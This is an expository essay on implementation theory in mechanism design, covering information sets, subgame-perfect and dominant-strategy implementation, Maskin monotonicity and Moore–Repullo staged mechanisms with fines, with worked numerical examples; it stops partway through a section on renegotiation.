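# Implementing Social Choice Functions with Extensive-Form Games: Information Sets, Subgame-Perfect Outcomes and Dominant Strategies

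## Game forms, information sets and what it means to implement a rule

Implementation theory studies when a group can reach the outcomes it wants by playing a game whose designer does not know what the players want. It belongs to mechanism design, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes as the "engineering" side of economic theory, where the theorist starts from a social goal and works back to an institution that would attain it. Leonid Hurwicz laid the formal foundations in papers of 1960 and 1972. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) calls the first general solution to the harder problem of designing a mechanism with no bad equilibria. The theory covers auctions, elections, public works and contracts between firms.

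### The designer's problem

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, explain the problem using a club that is writing its constitution. The members do not yet know how they will feel about future decisions, but they may already agree on what the club should do in each eventuality. Nobody could enforce a clause that made the decision depend directly on the members' preferences, because no court will ever observe them. An outsider can, however, see who voted and penalise a member who did not. The members therefore write a voting procedure, which they want to lead to the agreed decision whatever they come to prefer.

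Moore and Repullo use the example of two firms, a supplier and its customer, to explain why parties might not leave everything to later bargaining. Once both firms know their costs and demand, they could probably strike an efficient bargain. But they may also want their deal to spread risk between them, or to make it worth investing in the relationship beforehand, and late bargaining will not in general achieve these goals.

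A *state*, written θ, is a full description of whatever bears on the agents' preferences. A *social choice function* f assigns one outcome f(θ) to each state; a social choice correspondence may assign several. The *designer* is whoever writes the rules, in this case the members themselves at an earlier date. The rules make up a *game form*, or mechanism, which Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, define as an ordinary game tree with physical outcomes at its ends in place of payoffs. The agents' preferences, which depend on the state, supply the payoffs and turn the game form into a game, so the same tree becomes a different game when those preferences change.

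Implementation is difficult only because the game form must be fixed before anyone knows the state. Maskin and Moore note that if the outcome could depend directly on θ, it would be trivial to choose f(θ) in state θ. Since it cannot, the state can affect the outcome only through the agents' choices, and one set of rules has to work in every state.

Maskin's example shows that this can be done. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants one that each of them ranks first or second. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

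| State | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Rule prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Asking them does not work. Suppose the authority follows their reports when they agree and tosses a coin between oil and gas when they differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1, and the authority ends up tossing a coin every time. Now let Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right:

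| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays Top. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob expects Bottom, so he plays Right and gets gas. Each pair of choices is the only *Nash equilibrium* in its state. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning which state it is in.

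### Who knows what

Alice and Bob know each other's rankings. This is the assumption of *complete information*, under which the state is common knowledge among the agents but unknown to the designer and the courts. It suits small groups with a shared history. In *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Serrano (2003) gives the example of a home owner and a building contractor who both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, though neither could prove it to a judge. Moore and Repullo suggest a team of employees who know their working conditions better than their manager does.

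In auctions and large elections, the natural assumption is usually *private preferences*, under which each agent knows only his or her own. An agent who doesn't know what the others want will struggle to predict what they will do, and Nash equilibrium relies heavily on such predictions. One remedy is to give the agents probabilities over one another's preferences and let them maximise expected payoff, which leads to Bayesian equilibrium. A more robust remedy is to look for game forms in which everyone has a *dominant strategy*, a strategy at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. As Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) observe in *Implementation Theory*, an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess at anyone else's behaviour. However, far fewer rules can be implemented in dominant strategies.

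### When a rule counts as implemented

*Full implementation* requires that, in every state, the set of equilibrium outcomes equal the set of outcomes the rule prescribes. Maskin and Sjostrom also define *weak implementation*, which requires that at least one equilibrium exist in every state and that every equilibrium lead to a prescribed outcome, but allows some prescribed outcomes never to occur in equilibrium. The two definitions coincide for a social choice function because it prescribes only one outcome in each state.

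A much weaker standard requires only that the right outcome be *an* equilibrium outcome, typically that of the equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth. The revelation principle provides implementation in this sense. It is the theorem that lets a theorist replace any mechanism with one in which agents simply report what they know. This weaker standard is still commonly used. For example, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) adopts it under the name "partial implementation".

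With complete information, the lax standard is almost trivial to meet. Moore and Repullo show this with a mechanism in which all agents announce the state simultaneously. If they all announce the same θ, the outcome is f(θ); otherwise it is one they all detest. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is any unanimous lie, because a lone dissenter only brings about the detested outcome. With ten possible states, the mechanism has at least ten equilibria in each state, nine of which rest on a unanimous lie. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that with three or more agents the designer does not need a detested outcome and can instead ignore a single dissenter, which produces the same false equilibria.

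Defenders of the lax standard reply that truth is a natural focal point, so agents will be honest if they expect honesty from one another. Moore and Repullo reject this with a good counterexample, in which a manager wants a team to work hard and the team would rather shirk. If some agreed lie lets them all shirk, it is hard to see why they would settle on the truth. The focal-point defence is safest where agents have nothing to gain jointly from lying, and a designer can seldom count on that. Maskin and Sjostrom note that extra equilibria are less of a worry with dominant strategies, which is why writers on that subject often do not insist on full implementation. Elsewhere the designer has to eliminate the bad equilibria, which Maskin did by adding extra messages and Moore and Repullo did by having the agents move in stages.

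### Histories, information sets and subgames

When agents move in stages, it matters what each has seen. The definitions below follow Osborne's *Strategic and extensive games* (2005), with small additions. A *history* is a sequence of actions from the start of the game up to some point, and a terminal history is one after which nobody moves. The rules specify which agent moves after each nonterminal history. They also group the histories after which a given agent moves into *information sets*. An agent called on to move knows which information set the play has reached but not which history inside it. The same actions must be available after every history in a set, because otherwise the agent could tell histories apart by the actions available.

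In a game with *perfect information*, every information set contains a single history, so each agent knows all the earlier moves when choosing an action. *Perfect recall* is weaker and concerns only an agent's memory of what they themselves knew and did. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) defines it as the requirement that any two histories in the same information set contain the same record of that agent's earlier information sets and actions. For example, a club member who cannot remember whether she has already voted does not have perfect recall.

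An agent's *strategy* specifies one action for each of their information sets, including those that the agent's own earlier choices rule out. The definition covers these because equilibrium reasoning depends on what agents would do at points they never reach.

A *subgame* is a part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. It begins at a history that is alone in its information set, contains everything that can follow, and never splits an information set. The whole game is a subgame, and any smaller one is a proper subgame. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In a finite game with perfect information, one finds it by *backward induction*, working out the best action at the last moves, taking those as settled, and going back a step at a time to the start. Moore and Repullo's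 mechanisms relax perfect information slightly. Everyone knows the full history at the start of each stage, but several agents may then move at once. A new subgame still begins at each stage.

### One small game, played blind and in sight

A club's treasurer books the hall for the summer party, and its secretary books the band. Each must choose Friday or Saturday. If both choose Friday, the payoffs are (2,1), with the treasurer's listed first. If both choose Saturday, they are (1,2). If they choose different days, neither booking is worth anything to anyone, so the payoffs are (0,0).

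If neither officer sees the other's booking, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both book Friday and one in which both book Saturday. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each officer picks his or her own favourite day with probability 2/3. Each officer's expected payoff is then 2/3, less than he or she would get from a party on either day.) In the tree, the treasurer moves first, and the secretary's two histories, "he booked Friday" and "he booked Saturday", are in one information set. No proper subgame can start at either history, so subgame perfection adds no restriction and both pure equilibria are subgame perfect. The secretary could book a week after the treasurer and the game would be the same, as long as nobody told her what he had done. Consistent with this, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) distinguishes static from dynamic mechanisms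 by whether each agent has exactly one situation in which to act, as the uninformed secretary does.

Now let her see the treasurer's booking. Her information set splits in two, and her strategy has to say what she will do after each day. She has four plans:

| Treasurer books | Always Friday | Always Saturday | Match him | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friday** | 2,1 | 0,0 | 2,1 | 0,0 |
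| **Saturday** | 0,0 | 1,2 | 1,2 | 0,0 |

Osborne analyzes a tree with exactly these payoffs and finds three Nash equilibria. In the first, the treasurer books Friday and the secretary plans to match whichever day he books. In the second, he books Friday and she plans on Friday regardless. In the third, he books Saturday because she plans on Saturday regardless. The third depends on a threat she would not carry out, because if he booked Friday, she would have to choose between a party worth 1 to her and no party, and she would take the party. Each of her two information sets now begins a proper subgame, and in each her only best action is to match him. The treasurer therefore compares 2 from Friday with 1 from Saturday and books Friday. Backward induction leaves only the first equilibrium, with payoffs (2,1).

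Osborne is cautious about this reasoning in longer games. He describes one in which a player can take 2 at once and end the game, or continue and get at most 1. If she continues, she has given up the higher payoff, yet subgame perfection requires her opponent to keep assuming that she will choose sensibly at her next move. Nobody in the party game has to assume this about a player who has already chosen badly, because the secretary moves last and only has to compare her own payoffs.

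The example so far is a game because its payoffs are fixed. To turn it into a game form, we replace the payoffs with outcomes (Friday party, Saturday party, no party) and let the officers' preferences vary by state. Each officer may prefer either day, but both always prefer a party to no party, so there are four states. If the secretary cannot see the treasurer's choice, the game form has a Friday equilibrium and a Saturday equilibrium in every state, so it cannot fully implement any social choice function. If the secretary can see it, each state has one subgame-perfect outcome, a party on the day the treasurer prefers. The game form then fully implements the rule "hold the party on the treasurer's day" in subgame-perfect equilibrium, though this does not show that the club should want that rule.

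The two versions differ only in an information set. One effect of this difference is to determine which threats are credible. When the secretary can see the booking, the game includes a point at which she must decide whether to carry out her threat to insist on Saturday, and the treasurer can consider whether she would. When she cannot see it, no such point exists, so if he expects her to choose Saturday, he has no grounds for dismissing that expectation.

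Information sets also determine what a strategy can react to, which matters most when preferences are private and the designer wants dominant strategies. If the secretary sees the booking, matching it is a dominant strategy, because it is at least as good for her as any other plan whatever the treasurer does. If she can't see it, neither of her two plans is dominant. But letting others see an early move can also deprive the agent who makes it of a dominant strategy. Suppose three members choose between two candidates by majority. In a secret ballot, voting for one's favourite is a dominant strategy. If they vote aloud in turn, the other two might plan to vote against whatever the first voter says. She would then get her favourite elected only by voting for the rival, so an honest vote is no longer dominant for her.

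## Check first whether a one-shot game is enough

A simultaneous game is easier to explain and run than a staged one, and its designer has no intermediate moves to hide or disclose, so it is worth checking first whether one is enough. With dominant strategies, a one-shot game can implement any rule that a staged game can. Stages become useful with Nash equilibrium among agents who know one another's preferences, because one-shot games then fail to implement some rules that many people would consider fair.

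### Stages add nothing in dominant strategies

A social choice function's *direct mechanism* is the one-shot game in which all agents report their preferences at the same time and the designer applies the function to the reports. The function is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in this game. The *revelation principle*, which Maskin and Sjostrom trace to Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), implies that a function is strategy-proof if some game form implements it in dominant strategies.

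To prove this, suppose a game tree of any length gives every agent a dominant strategy for each possible ranking, and that these strategies always lead to the outcome f prescribes. Let a clerk play the tree for everyone. Each agent gives the clerk a ranking, and the clerk uses the strategy that is dominant for that ranking. The agents now face the direct mechanism for f. Suppose Ann, whose true ranking is R, could do better by reporting R′, given some set of reports by the others. Then in the original tree, the strategy for R′ would beat the strategy for R against the strategies the clerk plays for the others. This is impossible because the strategy for R is dominant, so Ann cannot gain by lying.

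The argument needs only that a strategy is a complete plan, which an agent can hand over before play begins, so it holds for any number of stages and whatever each agent observes. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) applies the same equivalence to mechanisms with payments, and notes that a designer might still want an indirect mechanism because it is simpler or lets agents express themselves more naturally.

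The reverse does not hold, because turning a strategy-proof rule into a staged game can destroy the dominant strategies, as happened when the three club members voted aloud. Nagel and Saitto (2025) show in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that keeping them often means severely limiting what agents observe.

### Few voting rules are strategy-proof

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to elections with finitely many alternatives, where voters may hold any strict ranking of them and at least three alternatives can win. Under these conditions, every strategy-proof social choice function is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite among the alternatives that can win.

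Gibbard's more general theorem is about game forms in which chance plays no role. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* gives Gibbard's definitions. A game form is "straightforward" if every player has a dominant strategy whatever their ranking of the outcomes, and a player is a dictator if, for each possible outcome, they have a strategy that forces it. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. This holds however the ballot is designed, and even if there is a series of ballots.

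Under the Borda rule, for example, a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. With four candidates, each voter gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; then b, a, c, d; then c, b, a, d. Candidate b wins with 10 points to 9 for a. If the first voter instead reports a, d, c, b, then b drops to 8 and a wins. Maskin and Sjostrom recall that Borda knew of this weakness and intended his scheme only for "honest men".

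A one-shot game can be enough when the theorem's assumptions don't all hold. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. A designer who can rule out some rankings in advance, usually by introducing payments, may also find a one-shot game that works.

### Money helps, but somebody has to pay

Suppose agents have *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that each agent's payoff is the value they place on the chosen alternative plus any money they receive. A *Groves mechanism* chooses the alternative with the highest total reported value, then gives each agent a transfer equal to the other agents' reported values for that alternative, plus a term h that depends only on the others' reports. Each agent's payoff is then their own value for the alternative plus the others' reported values, plus h, which they can't affect. Reporting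 truthfully makes the mechanism choose the alternative that maximises this payoff, so it is a dominant strategy.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that every efficient mechanism with dominant strategies in this setting is a Groves mechanism. The result assumes that agents may have any valuation of the alternatives, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*.

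Two impossibility results follow, both named after Green and Laffont. If there is a status quo that everyone values at zero, no rule implementable in dominant strategies can always choose an efficient alternative, leave every agent at least as well off as under the status quo, and do without an outside subsidy. The same is true if the transfers must sum to exactly zero, since that is a stricter requirement than doing without a subsidy.

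This follows from the Groves formula, which gives each agent a payoff of S + h. Here S is the surplus, the largest total gain over the status quo that any alternative offers. Whatever the others' valuations, an agent could dislike every change just enough to reduce S to zero. Voluntary participation then requires h to be at least zero, and since h does not depend on the agent's own report, it can never be negative. Every agent therefore receives at least S. The n agents together receive at least nS, but the decision creates only S, so an outsider must supply at least (n − 1)S.

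Nakamura (2026), *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, shows precisely how much the designer would have to know about the surplus to escape this. The designer writes a family of mechanisms in advance, one for each positive number r. Once preferences are settled, somebody with outside information picks an r such that the surplus is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r. The agents then play the mechanism for that r.

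Each mechanism is a Groves mechanism with a charge k = (n − 1)r/n, equal to the lower bound on the surplus. If the reported surplus S is below k, the status quo stays and no money changes hands. Otherwise the efficient alternative goes ahead, and each agent receives the others' reported values minus k, for a payoff of S − k. Since S is at least k, nobody loses by participating. The agents' payoffs add up to n(S − k), which is no more than S exactly when S is no more than r, so the upper bound r prevents a deficit.

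Nakamura proves that widening even one of these sets of possible preferences brings the impossibility back, whatever rule and mechanisms the designer tries. Exact budget balance requires more information, because n(S − k) equals S only when S = r. With at least three alternatives, counting the status quo, the designer needs to know the exact surplus rather than just bounds.

Nakamura's example is a boundary dispute between two landowners. The figures here are invented and in thousands. Settlement A is worth 90 to the first owner and −10 to the second, who would lose some land. Settlement B is worth −10 to the first and 60 to the second. A is efficient, with a surplus of 80. Suppose a mediator, knowing only that the surplus lies between 50 and 100, sets r = 100, so that k = 50. The first owner's transfer is −10 − 50 = −60 and the second's is 90 − 50 = 40. Each owner ends up 30 better off,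 and the pair pays out a net 20. If the second owner falsely claimed that B was worth 100 to him, B would be chosen, but his transfer would be −10 − 50 = −60 and his true gain would fall from 30 to zero.

The choice of r matters a good deal:

| r | Decision | Each owner's gain | Money leaving the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | 50 | −20 (a subsidy) |
| 80 | A | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | A | 30 | 20 |
| 160 | A | 0 | 80 |
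| 200 | no settlement | 0 | 0 |

Any r from 80 to 160 satisfies the bounds. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy even when r is wrong, so the mediator can discover the mistake from the reports, but by then may have run a deficit or blocked a good settlement. A mediator who fears a deficit will tend to choose a high r, at the owners' expense.

Nakamura suggests that land records and crop yields could supply the bounds, but does not say what would motivate the mediator to collect this information and use it honestly. Asking the owners for r would not work, since both gain from a lower value. The requirement also gets stricter as the group grows. With two parties, the lower bound need only be half the upper, but with ten it must be 90 per cent. The approach therefore looks plausible for small disputes but poorly suited to public works.

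### What Nash equilibrium requires of a rule

If the agents know one another's preferences, the designer can settle for Nash equilibrium. The main constraint is then *Maskin monotonicity*. If a monotonic rule prescribes outcome a in state θ, it must also prescribe a in state θ′ whenever every agent still ranks no higher than a all the outcomes he or she ranked no higher than a in θ.

Every rule that a game form fully implements in Nash equilibrium has this property. If an equilibrium in state θ leads to a, each agent ranks a at least as high as every outcome he or she could reach by deviating alone. If a falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes to θ′, this remains true. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ and still lead to a, so full implementation requires the rule to prescribe a in θ′.

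The energy authority's rule passes this test. Alice ranks oil second in state 1 and last in state 2, so the test allows the rule to switch from oil to gas.

Moore and Repullo use the example of a bridge to show that monotonicity is less harmless than it looks. If a town should build a bridge, surely it should still build it when some households come to like the idea more. But a rule may also have to decide who pays. Suppose the households' willingness to pay is (1, 1, ..., 1) in the first state and (100, 1, ..., 1) in the second. If the bridge costs less than the number of households, building it is efficient in both states.

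Suppose there are ten households, the bridge costs 5, and the rule divides the cost in proportion to willingness to pay. In the first state, everyone pays 0.5. In the second, the first household should pay about 4.59 and the others about 0.05 each. But no household ranks "build, and everyone pays 0.5" lower than before. The first household likes it better than before, compared with having no bridge, and the other nine households' preferences are unchanged. Monotonicity therefore requires the town to keep charging everyone 0.5.

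The nine neighbours know that the first household now values the bridge at 100, and they would like it to pay more. But any deviation that would lower a neighbour's bill in the second state was also available in the first. That neighbour had the same preferences then and would have deviated, so the first state's equilibrium could not have been an equilibrium.

Part of the trouble is that a bridge is either built or not. Maskin and Sjostrom consider a seller who can deliver any quantity of a good. A buyer who comes to value the good more now prefers a slightly larger quantity at a slightly higher total price. The old outcome has fallen in the buyer's ranking relative to that one, so monotonicity no longer prevents the rule from changing the price.

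Spreading the moves over several stages doesn't by itself remove the constraint, because the proof also applies to the Nash equilibria of a game tree. Moore and Repullo's three-stage mechanism avoids the constraint only because subgame perfection rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

### When monotonicity is enough

With at least three agents, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. Maskin's theorem adds one condition, *no veto power*, which requires the rule to prescribe any outcome that at least n − 1 of the n agents rank top. This condition holds automatically in an economy with three or more agents who all want more for themselves, because no two of them agree on the best division of the goods.

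In the game behind the theorem, each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. If they all name the same state and an outcome the rule prescribes there, they get that outcome. A lone dissenter can obtain a different outcome, but only one that he or she would rank no higher than the agreed outcome if the state the others announced were true. In all other cases, the numbers determine which agent's named outcome is chosen.

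Suppose everyone agrees on a lie that leads to the wrong outcome. By monotonicity, some agent truly prefers an alternative that he or she would not have preferred in the announced state. That agent can dissent and get it, so the lie is not an equilibrium. When the announcements conflict, all agents except possibly one can get their favourite outcome by changing their numbers. Such a conflict can be an equilibrium only if at least n − 1 agents already have their favourite, and the no-veto-power condition then makes that outcome acceptable. Maskin and Sjostrom say that mechanisms like this one are not meant to be realistic.

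In elections where voters may hold any strict ranking and at least three candidates can win, any single-winner rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium is again dictatorial. Maskin and Sjostrom derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because every monotonic social choice function on that domain is strategy-proof. Rules that may select several outcomes can avoid dictatorship. With three or more agents, for example, a game can implement the rule that selects every outcome unless everyone strictly prefers the same alternative to it.

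### Why two agents are harder than three

When three agents report the state and one disagrees with the others, the designer can identify the dissenter, but when there are only two agents and they disagree, either could be lying. Suppose the first agent sends the equilibrium message for state θ and the second sends the one for θ′. The true state could be θ′, with the first agent deviating, or θ, with the second deviating. The designer has to assign this pair of messages a single outcome that rewards neither deviation. In θ′, the first agent must not prefer that outcome to the one the rule prescribes for θ′, and in θ, the second agent must not prefer it to the one the rule prescribes for θ.

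When there are goods to divide, such an outcome usually exists, since the designer can threaten to leave both agents with nothing. However, the no-veto-power condition cannot realistically be met with two agents, because n − 1 is then 1 and the rule would have to prescribe each agent's favourite.

Suppose there are two agents, who may have any strict rankings of the outcomes, and a rule that never prescribes an outcome when both would prefer another. Even if the rule may prescribe several outcomes, a game can implement it in Nash equilibrium only if one agent is a dictator. For each outcome a, one of the agents must be able to obtain a whatever message the other sends. Otherwise some pair of messages would leave both unable to reach a by changing their own message, and that pair would be a bad equilibrium when both ranked a first and the resulting outcome second. The same agent must also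 have this power over every outcome. If the first could always obtain a and the second could always obtain a different outcome b, no equilibrium would exist when the first ranked a top and the second ranked b top.

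## Build a game in stages when agents know one another's preferences

Agents who know one another's preferences can recognise each other's lies. In a one-shot game this may not help, because a liar can deter an accuser by planning to respond in a way that would hurt her. Moore and Repullo address this by making the accused agent move again after the accusation, when carrying out that plan would hurt him too.

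### A challenge and a choice

Moore and Repullo start with two agents dividing fixed amounts of two goods. In state C, both have Cobb–Douglas preferences, so each will give up some of one good in return for enough of the other. In state L, both have Leontief preferences and want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Both agents know the state. The rule prescribes the division f(C) in state C and f(L) in state L, but agent 1 prefers f(C) in both, so simply asking him would not reliably reveal the state. No one-shot game fully implements this rule in Nash equilibrium, because the rule is not monotonic. When the state changes from C to L, f(C) does not drop in either agent's ranking, yet the rule no longer selects it.

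The designer therefore adds two further divisions, x and y, and sets these rules:

1. Agent 1 announces a state. If he announces L, the outcome is f(L) and the game ends.
2. If he announces C, agent 2 either agrees, which makes the outcome f(C), or challenges him.
3. If she challenges, agent 1 chooses between x and y.

Agent 1 prefers x to y in state C and y to x in state L. A *preference reversal* is a pair of outcomes that one agent ranks in opposite ways in two states. The designer also makes sure that agent 1 prefers f(L) to y in state L, and that agent 2 prefers y to f(C) and f(C) to x.

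Suppose the state is L and agent 1 announces C. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 would answer a challenge by choosing y, which she prefers to f(C), so she challenges. Agent 1 foresees this and prefers f(L) to y, so he announces L. In state C, he would answer a challenge by choosing x, which agent 2 likes less than f(C), so she agrees and he can safely tell the truth. She prefers y to f(C) in state C too, so only the fact that agent 1 would choose x keeps her from making a false challenge.

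State L has a second, bad Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 announces C and plans to choose x if agent 2 challenges him, so she agrees. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, because a challenge would only get her x instead of f(C), and he already has the better of the two prescribed divisions. But in state L he prefers y to x, so his plan is an empty threat, like the secretary's threat to insist on Saturday, and subgame perfection rules it out. If both agents had to submit complete plans at the start, the bad equilibrium would remain.

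### Fines and test pairs

When agents value money, the designer can use the same idea for almost any rule. Moore and Repullo consider two agents with quasi-linear preferences and a public decision d, such as the size of a bridge. The rule specifies a decision and payments for each combination of the agents' preferences, θ₁ and θ₂. The game first establishes θ₁, then establishes θ₂ in the same way.

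Agent 1 announces that his preferences are θ₁. Agent 2 may agree or challenge him by naming different preferences φ₁. If she agrees, the game moves on to her own preferences. If she challenges, agent 1 pays a fine Δ and chooses between two options, x at price tₓ and y at price t_y. The designer has chosen this *test pair* so that an agent with preferences θ₁ would take x and one with preferences φ₁ would take y. The game ends with the option he takes.

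| Agent 1 takes | Verdict on the challenge | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 receives | Designer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | justified | t_y + Δ | t_y + Δ | 0 |
| x | unjustified | tₓ + Δ | tₓ − Δ | 2Δ |

Agent 1's fine makes lying unprofitable. He pays it whether he takes x or y, so it doesn't affect his choice between them. If he takes y, agent 2 receives his fine as a reward for exposing the lie. If he takes x, she pays a fine herself, which deters false accusations. The designer cannot give these fines to agent 1, because he would then take x for the money even when he preferred y. With three or more agents, an uninvolved agent can receive them, so no money has to leave the group.

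For this to work, Δ must exceed anything an agent could gain by lying or by letting a lie pass. Moore and Repullo therefore assume that the payoffs from the rule and from the test options are bounded. With more than two agents, each agent's preferences need to be known by only one other agent, who can do the challenging.

### A good worth 14 or 10

*Subgame Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives a numerical version taken from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has a good that costs her nothing to produce. It is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both know the quality, but a court could not verify it. They want to trade in either case, at a price equal to the good's value to the buyer.

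The buyer announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays the seller 14. If he says "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge him. After a challenge, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives the 6 and the third party passes the fine on to her. If he refuses, she pays the third party 9 as well, and each of them gets the good with probability 1/2.

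In the test pair, the buyer thus chooses between buying the good for 6 and getting it free with probability one half. Getting the good for certain rather than with probability one half is worth 7 to him if the quality is high and 5 if it is low, so he buys at 6 only if the quality is high.

| Course of play | Buyer's payoff, high quality | Buyer's payoff, low quality | Seller's money | Third party's money |
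|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 14 − 14 = 0 | 10 − 14 = −4 | 14 | 0 |
| "Low", no challenge | 14 − 10 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "Low", challenge, he buys | 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 | 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 0 |
| "Low", challenge, he refuses | 7 − 9 = −2 | 5 − 9 = −4 | −9 | 18 |

If the quality is high and the buyer says "low", he will buy after a challenge, because buying gives him −1 and refusing gives him −2. The seller will therefore challenge, since that gets her 15 and accepting gets her 10. So the buyer does better to say "high" and get 0. If the quality is low, he would refuse to buy after a challenge. Aghion and colleagues put the seller's payoff in that case at −4, counting her half-chance of getting the good as worth 5 to her. If she has no use for the good, her payoff is −9. Both are worse than the 10 she gets by accepting, so she doesn't challenge a truthful "low".

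The fine cannot be much smaller. If the seller catches the buyer lying, the buyer gets 14 − 6 = 8, less the fine. An honest buyer gets 0, so the fine has to exceed 8.

### What the theorem covers

Moore and Repullo's general theorem drops the assumption that payoffs are linear in money, but it still needs something over which the agents' interests conflict. They call an environment *economic* if it contains a divisible private good, such as money, in fixed supply, which the designer can redistribute freely and of which every agent always wants more. It must also meet four conditions:

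- Every outcome that the rule prescribes leaves each agent with some of the good.
- For each prescribed outcome a, there is an efficient outcome b that also leaves everyone with some of the good and that at least one agent likes no better than a.
- For any two states, some agent strictly prefers x to y in one and y to x in the other, where x and y again leave everyone with some of the good.
- Every agent has a favourite outcome in every state.

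With three or more agents in an economic environment, every rule has a game of at most three stages that fully implements it in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the rule is not monotonic or prescribes several outcomes. Choosing among a fixed list of candidates is not an economic environment, and whether a staged game can implement a voting rule depends on a finer test, Abreu and Sen's Condition α.

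With two agents, the designer also needs an outcome that is bad for both because, as in one-shot games, nobody can tell who is lying when the two disagree. Each agent must always rank this outcome strictly below every outcome that the rule prescribes or the tests use, and no higher than whatever either agent would pick from the outcomes on offer. If the designer can destroy the private good, leaving both agents with none of it often meets these conditions. Agents who announce different outcomes both get the bad one. To expose a lie, an agent therefore goes along with the other's announcement but adds a positive number to it, which gives him or her the right to name a different state.

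With three or more agents, everyone first announces a state and an outcome. If they all agree, they get that outcome. For each possible lie, the rules designate one agent who may object by naming a different state, which starts a test. If the objector is right, the only equilibrium of the test lets that agent pick any outcome. If the objector is wrong, the test has an equilibrium whose outcome that agent likes no better than the agreed one.

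Usually the test can directly follow the announcements, so the game has two stages. A third is needed when every suitable x would be better for everyone than the agreed outcome a, because an agent might then object falsely just to obtain x. In that case, the designer puts the efficient outcome b between a and x. The objector likes b no better than a. Since b is efficient, somebody else prefers it to x and has no reason to move the game to the last stage. This general game needs at most three stages, whereas the mechanism with fines takes three steps for each agent.

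Moore and Repullo offer the general game, which has simultaneous moves and very large strategy sets, as proof of what is possible and do not claim that it is realistic. But the theorem applies to some surprising cases. Suppose two partners in a risky project have agreed on a transfer between them that depends on how each has fared, which they know but a court does not. In every state, one wants a larger transfer and the other a smaller one, so their preferences over transfers alone do not distinguish the states. Their preferences over gambles can, because Moore and Repullo assume that people become more willing to accept a given gamble as they grow richer. A partner's choice between a gamble and a sure sum can then show how much he or she has earned.

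Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava used one-shot games instead of stages, but assumed that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some other strategy and is sometimes worse. With three or more agents, they could implement essentially any rule that satisfies no veto power, including voting rules outside Moore and Repullo's theorem. Moore and Repullo acknowledge that this result applies more widely, but they argue in favour of their own simple games that it is clearer how people will play when they take turns.

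### Fines that nobody expects to pay

In equilibrium nobody pays a fine, but a fine deters agents only if they could pay it. The lying buyer above would have to come up with 15 for a good worth 14, and a firm near bankruptcy or an employee with no savings may not have the money. Moore and Repullo require that outcomes more extreme than any the rule prescribes be feasible, and they consider this plausible. It is less plausible when the rule already takes an agent close to his or her limit.

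Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, weaken the requirement for contracts between two parties. Their main theorem works with bounded payments, provided that the contract always leaves each party with something to lose and that both prefer its outcome to a fixed fallback, such as not trading. They also show how the parties can avoid playing the full mechanism. One party proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full mechanism. Since both can foresee how that would end, the proposer offers very nearly what the contract prescribes and the other accepts. Maskin and Tirole respond to the complaint that such mechanisms are unrealistic by saying that the purpose is to find out what rational parties could achieve by contract, and that nobody is recommending the general constructions for use.

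### When the parties renegotiate

A harder objection is that the punishments are wasteful, and the people who suffer them could agree to do something else. Suppose the quality in the example is high, the buyer says "low", the seller challenges and the buyer refuses to buy. If chance then gives the seller the good, which is worth nothing to her and 14 to him, they will surely trade, and if they split the gain equally, the price will be 7. Refusing is now worth ½ × 14 + ½ × 7 − 9 = 1.5 to the buyer, which is better than the −1 he gets by buying at 6. The seller would end up with ½ × 7 − 9 = −5.5 if she challenged, so she does not challenge and the buyer's lie succeeds.

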